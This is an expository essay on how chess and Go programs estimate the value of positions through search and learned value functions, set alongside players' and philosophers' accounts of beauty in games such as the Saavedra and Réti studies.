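# Machine evaluation and the sense of beauty in board games

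## Board games, search and the evaluation of positions

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no hidden information and no chance. Computer programs now play both better than any person, and they do it by assigning numbers to the positions they examine to estimate how the game will end. Human players also call some positions and moves beautiful, elegant or ugly. It is hard to discuss whether the programs' numbers are related to that beauty without knowing what the numbers are and how the programs calculate them.

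### How the games are won

In chess, each side starts with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares. White moves first and the players alternate. Under *Article 1* of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, the aim is to attack the opponent's king in such a way that the opponent has no legal move. This is checkmate, and it wins the game no matter how many pieces the winner has lost. If neither player can possibly give checkmate, the game is a draw. Because the result depends on the king rather than on the number of pieces, deliberately giving up a piece (a sacrifice) can be the best move. Sacrifices are common among brilliant moves, which human annotators mark with two exclamation points.

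Go has simpler rules and a bigger board. Under the American Go Association's concise rules (AGA, 1991), Black and White take turns placing stones on the empty intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed, but a connected group with no empty point next to it is captured and removed. After both players pass, each counts the empty points their surviving stones surround and subtracts the number of their stones that were captured, and the higher total wins. White receives 7.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point prevents draws.

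### The game tree and the value at its root

A position is the arrangement of pieces or stones on the board, whose turn it is, and any other facts needed to apply the rules, some of which can't be seen on the board. For chess, Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which laid out the basic design of chess programs, lists whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. Go requires a record of earlier positions because its rules forbid players to recreate one.

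Each legal move leads to a new position, each reply leads to another, and so on until the game ends. These positions form the game tree, with the current position at the root and the finished games at the tips. In a small example, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the game then ends. A White win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a Black win as −1.

| White's move | Results after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
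|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, −1 | −1 |
| B | +1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, −1, −1 | −1 |

Black moves last and picks the result that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest of its three results. White then picks move B, which has the highest of these values, so the root is worth 0. Move A loses for White because Black chooses after White and needs only one good reply, even though the other two replies lose for Black. A plain average of the results would rate A and B equally, at one third. Working backwards like this, assuming the opponent's best reply at every turn, is called minimax.

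The number that reaches the root is the game-theoretic value of the position, or the win, draw or loss that follows if both sides play perfectly. Shannon noted that every chess position has such a value, though there is no practical way to find it in general. The starting position is usually believed to be a draw, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced AlphaZero. Shannon also imagined a game between two players who knew the value. They would look over the pieces, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

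Perfect values are also coarse. Chess has only three, so a position with checkmate on the next move and one that takes eighty precise moves to win both count as +1, though a person would be unlikely to describe them in the same way.

### Why a program has to estimate

Real games such as chess and Go have too many variations for a machine to work back from all the final positions. For chess, Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position and a game of 40 moves by each side, which gives 10<sup>120</sup> variations. A machine checking a million of them a second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Go has far more variations. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the program that went on to beat the champion Lee Sedol. It gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position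 and 150 moves per game for Go, against 35 and 80 for chess. This makes roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible sequences in Go.

So a program stops early and replaces the rest of the tree with an estimate from a value function, which takes a position and returns the expected result of the game. Shannon's example was simple enough to calculate by hand. It gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each available move. His small example tree has the same shape as the one above but has estimates of this kind at its tips. The lowest values under White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move and the root is worth +1. The program passes values back as before, along with any errors in the estimates.

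In today's strongest programs, the value function is a neural network trained on the results or evaluations of a very large number of games and positions. AlphaZero's network has a second output, a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move. The value function reduces the depth of the search tree by letting the program stop following a line before the game ends, and the policy reduces its breadth by letting the program skip most of the moves at each step.

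Search means examining possible continuations before choosing a move. An engine is a complete game-playing program, which normally combines search with an evaluation. Engines differ greatly in how much they rely on each. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source engine that dominates computer chess tournaments, report that version 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 a second in chess and relied on its network to choose them well.

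AlphaGo and AlphaZero also pass values back differently, using Monte Carlo tree search. This method scores a move by the mean of all the evaluations beneath it, and it visits replies more often when they have done well for the player making them. In the toy tree, the mean under move A would start near one third, then fall towards −1 as more visits went to Black's winning reply. With enough visits, the mean approaches the minimax answer, as Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaGo paper.

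### Before and after search

A network's raw evaluation, the value it gives a position without any search, can be badly wrong in the middle of a fight. Shannon gave the example of an exchange of queens, in which White captures Black's queen and is nine points ahead until Black recaptures. He proposed applying the estimate only in quiet positions. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues describe the 2016 version of Stockfish as following the same principle, using a special search to resolve captures before applying its evaluation function.

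Networks have the problem in a milder form. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a network that at first favours a move that wins a pawn. Search then finds a dangerous reply, the estimate for that move falls, and the visits shift to a safer move. Braun also measured the gain from such corrections in Elo, the rating scale of competitive chess, on which a lead of 230 points corresponds to a winning probability of about 79 percent. Braun's small network rated 1,658 when it chose moves from its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

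Stronger networks lose less strength when they play without search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a network built for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Its rating was 2,374 when it played the policy's top choice and 2,466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best. These ratings don't convert neatly into human titles. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) cite a searchless network that was rated 2,895 against people in fast online games and 2,299 in a tournament among engines.

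The evaluation that an engine shows its users normally comes after search, and it can differ from the network's raw evaluation of the position. An engine may find an admired move through search even when the raw evaluation was no help, in which case the network doesn't deserve the credit. The two evaluations differ most for counter-intuitive moves, which look bad at first but prove best on deeper examination. Anyone comparing engine evaluations with human taste therefore has to say which one they used.

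### What the numbers mean

Chess engines traditionally report evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), which reflects how people learn to count material. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) adds that people often regard positions where other factors strongly outweigh material as "beautiful exceptions". The same post criticizes the unit because going from level to one pawn ahead leaves the opponent a game they can hold, going from one to two mostly decides it, and going from ten to eleven changes nothing.

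Leela's network instead predicts the probabilities of a win (*W*), a draw (*D*) and a loss (*L*), which can be combined into a single number. The expected score on a scale from 0 to 1 is *W* + *D*/2, and the expected result on a scale from −1 to 1 is *W* − *L*. The two scales carry the same information, because doubling the expected score and subtracting 1 gives the expected result. The calculation below uses a sample line of engine output from the post.

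| Scale | Value for the sample position |
|---|---|
| Pawn units | +0.33 |
| Win, draw, loss | 39.5%, 32.4%, 28.1% |
| Expected score, 0 to 1 | 0.557 |
| Expected result, −1 to 1 | 0.114 |

An evaluation that combines the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss into one number can be zero for both a tense struggle and a dead position, a difference that a spectator would notice. Leela's developers compare two drawn games from the Top Chess Engine Championship. In one, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela's network gave both sides real winning chances and kept the probability of a draw below one half until about move 50. In the other, Leela's draw probability was high from early on, and the developers call the game long and boring.

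Pawn units also no longer correspond closely to the value of a pawn. Since version 15.1, Stockfish has tied an evaluation of +1 to the likelihood of winning. According to the project's Stockfish FAQ, that likelihood is 50 percent, based on games between equal copies of the engine, and 0.0 means a draw nearly every time. Two people playing on from the same position could expect a much less certain result. The scale also changes between versions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a test log for development versions of Stockfish, records a change after which an old reading of 78 centipawns appears as about 100. The change affected only the display, not the engine's play.

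The leading engines' evaluations are also not independent of each other. A strong Leela network scored all the training positions for Stockfish 19, so agreement between the two engines is weaker evidence than it looks.

Go programs have mostly reported a probability of winning rather than a margin of victory. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, AlphaGo would choose a 90 percent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 percent chance of winning by fifty. The article suggests that few people would make the same choice.

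### Three claims about beauty

Soon after AlphaGo's victory, Nielsen wrote in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that its developers had found a way to capture something very like a strong player's intuitive sense of position. Nielsen also cautioned that the word "intuition" covers many different mental activities, and that success with some of them is little evidence of success with the rest. The phrase "a sense of beauty" can lead to the same mistake, because people use it for at least three different claims.

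One claim is that an engine's evaluations correlate with beauty. Testing this requires human ratings of the beauty of positions or moves, along with an engine's evaluations of the same ones. The comparison has to use a single engine version and scale. It also has to account for the possibility that people admire certain moves partly because they win, in which case the evaluations would track winning and correlate with beauty only because winning affects what people admire.

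A different claim is that the network encodes beauty, meaning that its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) carry information about beauty. This could be true even if the final evaluation did not reflect it. Monroe and colleagues found features inside a chess network that correspond to forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and to pins, where a piece cannot safely move because it shields a more valuable one. The network was trained to predict only moves and game results, with no labels for either tactic. To look for beauty in the same way, researchers would need a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen property from the activations. They would have to test the probe on new positions and rule out that it was detecting a simpler property, such as the presence of a sacrifice. Even a successful probe would not show whether the network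 uses the information.

The third claim is that the system appreciates beauty, meaning that it responds to a thing's aesthetic qualities as worth attention for their own sake. People disagree about what this requires. Neither a correlation nor a probe can establish it, since both are compatible with a system whose behavior is influenced only by the result. The evidence would have to include some response to beauty that the pursuit of winning does not explain, and on some views it would also have to show that the system has experiences.

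Shannon wrote that a machine of his design would play "brilliantly" (the quotation marks are his) up to its limits, because it would readily sacrifice a queen whenever the resulting gain fell within the range of its calculation. "Brilliantly" is a spectator's description of a move that the machine chose by taking maxima and minima. It is easy to mistake such a description for part of the engine's output, and chess websites make it easier by printing the word "brilliant" next to engine analysis. According to its FAQ, Stockfish does not supply these labels; the websites add them, often based on the engine's evaluations.

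The three claims bear on one another unevenly. If the network's raw evaluations correlate with beauty, then the network encodes at least some information about beauty, because it computed those evaluations. A correlation that appears only after search would not show this, since the search could have produced it. Appreciating beauty presumably requires some encoding of the relevant qualities, but it does not require beautiful positions to have high evaluations, since a chess player can be charmed by an idea that loses. All three claims depend on a standard of beauty from outside the program, which for now has to come from people who know the games.

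## What players and philosophers call beautiful in a game

Chess players use "beautiful", "elegant", "brilliant", "creative" and "difficult" almost interchangeably when they talk about a game they have just watched. But the words mean different things, and an engine's evaluation could correlate with one of these qualities and not with the others.

### Five words of praise

Beauty is the broadest term. Players use it for anything in the game that they would gladly look at again, with or without a sacrifice. The grandmaster John Nunn gives an example in the foreword to *Secrets of Spectacular Chess* by Levitt and Friedgood (2008). In a 1974 game, Anatoly Karpov blocked the open file with his own bishop to stop his opponent from exchanging rooks. He then lined up his rooks behind the bishop, while Black had no room to do the same. Nunn had thought of slow manoeuvring as a last resort, but this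 game convinced him that strategy could have a beauty of its own.

Elegance is beauty that comes from economy. The standard example is the Saavedra study of 1895. A study is a composed endgame with a set task, such as "White to play and win", and ideally a single solution. In this one, White has a king and a pawn against a king and a rook. When the pawn reaches the last row, it would normally become a queen, but Black could then give up the rook and force stalemate, a draw in which the player to move is not in check and has no legal move. White promotes the pawn to a rook instead and wins. Rachels, in *Chess As Art*, calls the study simple, economical and elegant, and reports that audiences of chess players laugh and applaud at the end.

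A chess move can seem brilliant when it breaks traditional rules and looks bad at first but leads to a win, according to U of T Engineering's account of research on chess creativity at the University of Toronto. Its example is Bobby Fischer's queen sacrifice against Donald Byrne in the "Game of the Century" in 1956, when Fischer was 13. Not every counter-intuitive move is brilliant in this sense, since many awkward defensive moves win no admiration.

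Creativity concerns where an idea came from, so nobody can judge it from the board alone. Levitt and Friedgood point out that a slightly altered copy of a great study might be just as beautiful as the original, though critics would rightly disparage it. They also reproduce a study that Nunn found in 1995 by exploring an endgame database, which lists the result of perfect play for every position with a few pieces. White wins by pushing a pawn one square when two seems necessary, because a later position is bad for whichever side has to move. The database already contained the win, and Nunn's contribution was to see that it was worth showing.

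Difficulty depends on the solver. Levitt and Friedgood admire both a 1953 study by Richter and a problem by Dreyers. The study is very hard because White starts by moving the king away from the action, and the reason becomes clear only three moves later. In the problem, White gives away two of the three pieces that accompany the king and still forces checkmate on the fifth move. Black has only one possible reply at each turn, so experienced solvers find problems of this kind fairly easy.

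### What the praise is about

A value function takes a position as its input, so it matters whether a position by itself can be beautiful. Some players think it can. In *Chess and Beauty*, a tournament player describes a favourite position in which the pieces seem to have landed at random, like a crazy painting. But the player adds that absurd earlier moves, or a trivial win for one side, would spoil it. The position's beauty therefore depends partly on how it arose and on the chances being nearly equal, neither of which can be seen at a glance.

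Single moves get most of the praise for beauty. Frank Marshall's queen move to g3 against Levitsky, which let the queen be captured, is often called the most beautiful ever played. *Chess and Beauty* doubts that most masters would agree today, because the tactics are simple, several other moves also win, and Marshall was already a piece ahead. These reasons all concern moves that Marshall could have played or that might have followed. Siegbert Tarrasch, a leading player of an earlier generation, made the same point in an epigram: "The beauty of a move lies in the thought behind it".

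Levitt and Friedgood apply the word "beautiful" to what they call a move-set. This can be a sequence of one or more moves, or a group of related sequences, including unplayed variations that explain the moves played. This is the most convincing answer because it can also explain why a position or a single move seems beautiful to people who can see at least some of the play around it. A comparison of a machine's raw evaluations with human taste would therefore have to follow the evaluation through the whole solution.

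### From achievement to paradox

Emanuel Lasker, world champion for 27 years, devoted one of the six parts of his chess manual (1925) to aesthetic effect. In Levitt and Friedgood's summary, Lasker held that the effect depends on what the pieces achieve. Ideally they carry out a difficult and vital task that can be done in only one way, and the achievement is greater if fewer pieces do it. Lasker's favourite example seems to have been a study by Ratner in which White's bishop must first go to e2, because Black can draw if it goes to f1 or d3 instead.

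Uniqueness and economy can't be enough, however. Levitt and Friedgood give the example of a checkmate in one move with only two kings and a rook on the board. It has a single solution and no spare pieces, but it would please nobody except perhaps a complete beginner. They largely accept Lasker's theory but warn that "achievement" is ambiguous, because the pieces, the player, the solver and the composer each achieve something different.

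Lasker also compared chess to theatre. In a passage that Roudavski quotes, he wrote that the spectator enjoys "history, drama" and that human actors could present the same drama on a stage with no loss of effect. This claim is doubtful, because someone who has never learned the rules of chess can follow a play but will get nothing from the Saavedra study. The philosopher Harold Osborne, writing about chess in 1964, used the term "intellectual beauty" for beauty that people grasp by understanding something rather than by looking at it. Mathematical proofs are the usual comparison. Rachels makes it too, and adds that proofs and chess studies can share an element of "delightful surprise".

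*Computational Aesthetics and Chess as an Art Form* (Iqbal and Yaacole, 2005) reports a 1993 argument by another philosopher, P. N. Humble, that the principles of beauty in chess are essentially elements of effective play. On his view, a player who is trying to win is not neglecting beauty. If Humble is right, some correlation between beauty and an engine's evaluation would not be surprising.

These accounts rest on their authors' own experience of chess. The psychologist Stuart Margulies tried to get principles from other people's judgements. In a study published in 1977, Margulies showed expert players pairs of positions and asked them to choose the one with the more beautiful solution. Iqbal and Yaacole list the eight principles that Margulies drew from the choices:

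- Break a rule of thumb and succeed.
- Use the weakest piece that will do the job.
- Use all of that piece's power.
- Give more aesthetic weight to the critical pieces.
- Use one giant piece in place of several minor ones.
- Employ a theme.
- Avoid bland, stereotyped play.
- Do not expect strangeness or difficulty to produce beauty.

Asking people to choose between two solutions avoids the problem that some people rate more generously than others. But their choices don't show how much each principle counts when two conflict, as the preferences for a weak piece and for a giant one easily could. Anyone who wants to turn such a list into a computer score has to supply the weights. The last principle also seems to conflict with Lasker's view that the difficulty of the task is part of the ideal. Perhaps the two can be reconciled, since a task can be hard for the pieces but easy for the solver,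 as in Dreyers's problem.

Levitt, a grandmaster, and his co-author Friedgood identified four elements of beauty in chess through what they call "instinctive factor analysis" of the chess they enjoyed. They define each element partly by the reaction it causes.

Paradox is the shock of a move that seems impossible, such as promoting a pawn to a rook in the Saavedra study when a queen is available. The shock depends on the player's experience. An obvious queen sacrifice no longer surprises a grandmaster, but a move that weakens the pawns may. A move has depth when its point is well hidden and becomes clear only later, like the king move that opens Richter's study. Geometry covers patterns, such as a bishop tracing a diamond back to its starting square while a rook tries to keep up. More loosely, it includes patterns that are not spatial, such as a problem in which pawns promote to each of the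 four possible pieces. Flow is the smoothness of a long sequence that keeps up its tension, as in a study by Henri Rinck in which White's king chases a bishop across the board until the bishop runs out of safe squares.

The four elements rest on a theory of pleasure. A position creates tension, and the viewer enjoys its release on seeing how the solution works. If the idea is too simple, it creates little tension, and if it is too complex, the viewer never resolves the tension. This explains why the same study can bore one player and baffle another. A fixed score for a position would therefore have to assume a certain kind of viewer. Levitt and Friedgood assume an experienced player of some sophistication, but they reject the idea of a formula for ranking problems. They say that there is nothing "real" about their categories, which will survive only if people find them useful.

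### Good shape in Go

Iqbal and Yaacole found much less writing about beauty in Go than in chess. Go players do have an everyday word, "shape" (*katachi* in Japanese), that mixes beauty with strength. It means the local pattern a player's stones make. Shape is good when the stones work together efficiently, so that the opponent struggles to cut them apart or capture them.

The best-known bad shape is the empty triangle, which consists of three stones on the corners of a small square whose fourth corner is empty. In the middle of the board, three stones in a straight line have eight empty points next to them, and the opponent has to fill all eight to capture them. Three stones in an empty triangle have only seven, because two of the stones share one of these points. The third stone also often does little to connect the other two, because stones that touch diagonally can already join at either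 of two points. If the opponent takes one, their owner can take the other.

Go players learn to see the empty triangle as clumsy, which saves them a good deal of calculation. When strong players call a move good shape, they are both admiring it and predicting that it will hold up in a fight. Such predictions sometimes fail, and an empty triangle is occasionally the best move on the board. Players may then enjoy it more because it is normally ugly, much as the experts in Margulies's study liked solutions that broke a rule of thumb.

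A program doesn't need a sense of beauty to prefer good shape. Good shape helps to win games, so training on results alone could lead a network to favour it.

### Réti's study, move by move

In 1921 Richard Réti, a leading player and chess writer, published a study with an almost empty board. Chess notation labels the columns a to h from White's left and the rows 1 to 8 from White's side. White has a king on h8 and a pawn on c6, while Black has a king on a6 and a pawn on h5. White is to move and must draw.

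White's position looks hopeless. Black's pawn needs four moves to reach h1 and become a queen. White's king needs seven moves to get to h1 but has time for only five. White's own pawn can't save the game alone, because Black's king can capture it in two moves.

| Move | White | Black | What is going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | King to g7 | Pawn to h4 | White's king starts down the long diagonal |
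| 2 | King to f6 | King to b6 | White was about to reach its own pawn and escort it |
| 3 | King to e5 | King takes c6 | White was threatening to go to either pawn |
| 4 | King to f4 | Pawn to h3 | White's king is now close enough |
| 5 | King to g3 | Pawn to h2 | |
| 6 | King takes h2 | | Only the kings remain, so the game is a draw |

White was two moves short, and Black used exactly two moves to capture the pawn on c6. If Black instead pushes the pawn to h3 on move 3, White's king goes to d6 and supports the white pawn's advance, and both sides get a queen, which also draws. Pushing the pawn to h3 on move 2 leads to the same result. Rachels attributes the trick to the geometry of the board. A king moves one square in any direction, so going from h8 to h1 through the middle takes seven moves, the same as going straight down the edge.

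Lasker's theory fits the study well. The king performs two tasks that seem incompatible, and only one move draws at each of White's first three turns. Some of Margulies's principles fit too, since the king makes full use of its diagonal step and is an exception to the usual method of counting whether it can catch a pawn. Osborne would have to call the beauty intellectual, because there is very little to look at.

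By Levitt and Friedgood's definitions, the study has all four elements. The draw is a paradox, the purpose of the first move stays hidden for a while, the route is geometrical, and the king's walk, though short, has flow. Humble's emphasis on the contest fits less well because no one was competing when Réti composed the study, although the king's route would please nobody if it didn't save the game.

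Réti's position has a game-theoretic value of 0, a draw, the same as two bare kings. With Black to move, the same arrangement of pieces is lost for White, and no one would print it in a book of studies. Rachels observes that a computer could solve the study by calculating all the moves. It could also produce the study by generating positions mechanically, but it would produce countless insignificant ones too, and someone would have to recognise the good one.

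### Whether a game played to win can be art

Réti thought that chess was an art, and few people dispute this for composed studies and problems. The novelist Vladimir Nabokov, who composed chess problems, called them "the poetry of chess" (quoted in Goodwin, 2022) and said that they demand the same virtues as other worthwhile art, including "splendid insincerity". Competitive games are a harder case. In *Aesthetics and Beauty*, Avni (2018) describes beauty as a major goal for composers but secondary for competitive players, who look for strong practical moves.

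Iqbal and Yaacole summarize the philosophical dispute. Catherine Lord grants that chess has aesthetic qualities such as surprise but argues that it is at most an aesthetic object, like a postage stamp, because nobody intends it as art. Humble replies that a game can at least be a work of minor art, with values that come from the contest itself. Ravilious looks for beauty mainly in composed problems and denies that beauty is tied to competition.

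Against the argument from intention, Rachels says that some masters do intend their games to be beautiful, and that museums are full of objects whose makers gave no thought to art. Lasker had described chess as a struggle, but Rachels thinks the struggle is in producing the game, as Beethoven's was in composing, and not in the finished game.

This separation works better for some games than for others. Levitt won a best-game prize for beating David Howell in London in 2005. The attack ended with a quiet king move that Levitt had not foreseen when starting it, and Levitt says it was luck that the move was available. If the finish is beautiful, at least part of its beauty was unintended. That weakens Lord's argument if beauty is what makes something art, but not if art requires intention.

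Many tournaments award a brilliancy prize to the player of the most beautiful game, as Goodwin explains. One celebrated winner is Alexander Kotov's victory over Yuri Averbakh in Zurich in 1953. Kotov gave up his queen to drag White's king into the open, and Levitt and Friedgood admire the sacrifice all the more because he could not calculate it to the end and had to rely on judgement. They also find a flaw three moves later, when Kotov had two equally good ways to continue and chose the less pretty one. A second solution might be a serious defect in a composition, but they forgive it in a competitive game.

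Part of the admiration is for the player. Kotov's sacrifice might impress people less if it came from an engine that had calculated every line. Similarly, Rachels writes that it would be "a great disappointment" to learn that a computer had produced Fischer's win over Byrne, even though the moves would be the same.

### How far judges agree

Strong players seem to agree about what is beautiful in simple cases. Rachels reports that at the 1938 AVRO tournament the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to demonstrate checkmate in specially prepared positions, and almost all chose the more elegant way. Rachels gives no figures, and the elegant way may also have been the easiest to think of. Levitt and Friedgood report that the two of them agree with "surprising consistency" about which of their elements a piece of play contains, but they invented the elements together.

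Rankings of great moves show more disagreement. Alexei Shirov's bishop sacrifice against Veselin Topalov in 1998 came first in a book by John Emms and second on a list by the chess writer Tim Krabbé. Krabbé's first choice was a knight move by Boris Spassky from 1956 that gave up a piece for a pawn. Emms put it twelfth, and Levitt thinks it was a mistake that should have lost him the game. Some experts admire a move that others consider unsound, so Humble's link between beauty and effective play has exceptions, or at least disputed cases.

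*How Relevant Are Chess Composition Conventions?* (Iqbal, 2013) examined judges' scores for 145 composed chess problems in which White mates in three moves. The judges' scores did not correlate with one another or with those of a computer model of beauty. Iqbal suggests that the judges may have relied heavily on personal taste or rewarded conventions that matter more to composers than to ordinary players.

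The result makes a single expert's opinion a poor standard for testing a program. A fair test would need several raters for each position and would have to report how well they agree, because their disagreement limits how closely any program can match their ratings. But the result doesn't show that people disagree about beauty in general. If all the problems were fairly good, small differences in taste could have outweighed the differences in quality. A mixture of masterpieces and trivial checkmates would probably have produced more agreement.

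## How a value function learns from human games and self-play

The major chess and Go programs learned their value functions from the results of games, from moves that people had chosen, or from the evaluations of other programs, not from ratings of beauty. If human taste affects their evaluations, it came in through these data or through choices that programmers made by hand.

### The value of a position under a policy

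The expected result of a game depends on who is playing. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues therefore define the value of a position relative to a policy. The value is the average final result if both sides pick all their remaining moves from that policy:

*v*<sup>*p*</sup>(*s*) = E[*z* | position *s*, both sides play *p*]

Here *z* is the final result for the player to move (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and E is the expected value. If both sides play perfectly, this expected value is the game-theoretic value.

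The two values can be far apart, as the Saavedra study shows. White wins by promoting the pawn to a rook, the move that made the study famous, but only draws by promoting it to a queen. Just before the promotion, the game-theoretic value is +1. If players chose the queen nine times out of ten and otherwise played perfectly, the value under their policy would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.1. A network trained on their games would learn to output about 0.1, because these players so rarely choose the rook.

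A real position has too many continuations to calculate their average result directly, so a network estimates it from finished games. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the squared error (*z* − *v*)² between the result *z* and the prediction *v*.

Suppose the training data contains ten positions so similar that the network gives them all the same output. The player to move won six of the games, drew one and lost three.

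| Network's output | Error on each win | Error on the draw | Error on each loss | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.30 |

The best output is 0.3, the average result, (6 − 3)/10. The mean is the best output for any set of results, because the slope of the total error with respect to *v* is −2 times the sum of the differences *z* − *v*, and that sum is zero only when *v* is the mean. In this example the mean error is 0.81 + (*v* − 0.3)². The 0.81 comes from the spread of the results, and no single output can remove it.

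The network has far fewer weights than there are possible positions, so it has to treat many of them alike. Nobody specifies which ones, and training favours whatever grouping predicts results best. How a game was won makes no difference. One of the six wins might have come from a brilliant sacrifice and another from an opponent's blunder, and both go into the average as +1.

### Samuel's checkers program

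Programs adjusted their own evaluations long before large neural networks were practical. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program that scored a position by adding up features such as mobility, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. It also counted the difference in pieces, but it could not change the weight of that feature.

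The program trained by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each of its moves, Alpha compared its score for the earlier position with the score that search now returned. If the new score was higher, the old one had presumably been too low, and the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in Alpha's favour. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost several games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero in case Alpha was stuck.

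Samuel saw that because Alpha's target was another score from the same formula, the scores could agree perfectly while measuring something useless, such as the number of squares on the board. The fixed count of pieces prevented this by linking the scores to the goal of the game. If the sign of that count had been reversed, the program would have learned to play giveaway checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces.

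In another version of the program, which stored positions in memory, Samuel also had to make it finish won games. With two kings against one, nearly every move keeps the win, so the program could not tell which moves made progress. Samuel reduced a position's score slightly for each move needed to reach it, which made quick wins worth more than slow ones. This resembles the preference for economy that players call elegance, though Samuel added it for practical reasons.

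Samuel refused to program standard openings into either version. The version that stored positions followed many published games and soon learned to imitate the masters' opening play. Samuel used such games only to test the version that adjusted its weights. After 28 training games, people described its play as better than average, although its openings were unconventional and often weak. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) improved the procedure for book learning, which treats the recorded moves as the best ones and shifts the evaluation towards them. The evaluation can therefore pick up a master's preferences, even when the master chose a move for reasons other than its strength.

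### TD-Gammon and temporal-difference learning

A learning program has to work out which of its evaluations deserve credit for a result that comes only at the end of the game. Temporal-difference learning does this by comparing each estimate with the next one. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon, a racing game with dice, by this method.

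The network estimates the chances of each possible outcome. Let *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> be its estimate at step *t* that White will win. After the next move, the program changes the weights *w* by

Δ*w* = α (*Y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *Y*<sub>*t*</sub>) (∇*Y*<sub>*t*</sub> + λ∇*Y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + λ²∇*Y*<sub>*t*−2</sub> + …)

The learning rate α, a small number, scales the change to the weights. The first bracket is the latest change in the estimate. Each gradient ∇*Y* shows how the weights affect one estimate, so adding a multiple of it to the weights raises or lowers that estimate. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces *Y*<sub>*t*+1</sub>.

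For example, suppose the network gives White a 0.1 chance of winning, then 0.5, then 0.3, and White wins, which counts as 1. The successive changes are +0.4, −0.2 and +0.7. Before multiplication by α, the first estimate receives these corrections:

| λ | Calculation | Correction to the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.7 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.7 | 0.9 |

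With λ = 1, the correction equals the gap between the first estimate and the final result. The rule is then equivalent to training on the squared error, apart from small changes to the weights during the game. With λ = 0, the rule adjusts each estimate only toward the next one, so information about results moves back through the positions over many games. Lower values of λ also reduce the influence of a lucky roll near the end.

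Tesauro had already built Neurogammon, a network trained on recorded expert games, which won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon started with random weights and played both sides. Its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw position was about as strong as Neurogammon. Later versions also received the expert features that Tesauro had designed for Neurogammon and became much stronger. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

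Tesauro thought that learning without human teachers could be an advantage, because backgammon experts had recently abandoned many beliefs they once held almost unanimously. Robertie credited the program with some new strategies that improved on the usual play of top humans. The strongest versions still relied on human ideas, however, because they used the expert features as inputs. Self-play determined how much weight each feature received.

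### AlphaGo's human moves and self-play results

Programmers could write useful evaluation rules for chess by hand. But according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, no one found rules that worked well enough for Go, so programs had to learn from databases of games and later from self-play. AlphaGo learned from both, in three stages.

The first stage trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, by players ranked from 6 to 9 dan (strong amateur grades on that server). For each position, training raised the probability that the network assigned to the move the person had played. The network then predicted 57.0 percent of the moves in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier work.

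In the second stage, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. The network had started from human habits, but it now learned from the results of its games. Training made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. A good move in a lost game therefore became less likely, but over many games good moves tended to become more likely. The improved policy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original.

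The third stage trained a separate value network by minimising the squared error. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete games from KGS, and it did much worse on new games than on its training games.

| Training data for the value network | Error on training data | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Complete human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position from each self-play game | 0.226 | 0.234 |

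This is overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. The KGS data has about 184 positions per game. Consecutive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could identify a game and output its recorded result. The solution was to generate 30 million self-play games and take only one position from each.

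The second data set used self-play games and also took only one position from each game, so the comparison doesn't show that human games are unsuitable for training a value function. The AlphaGo Zero team later trained a combined policy and value network on KGS games and gave the value error only a hundredth of its normal weight. The network's value error was 0.177 on the training data and 0.185 on new games, so human records can train a value function if something prevents memorisation.

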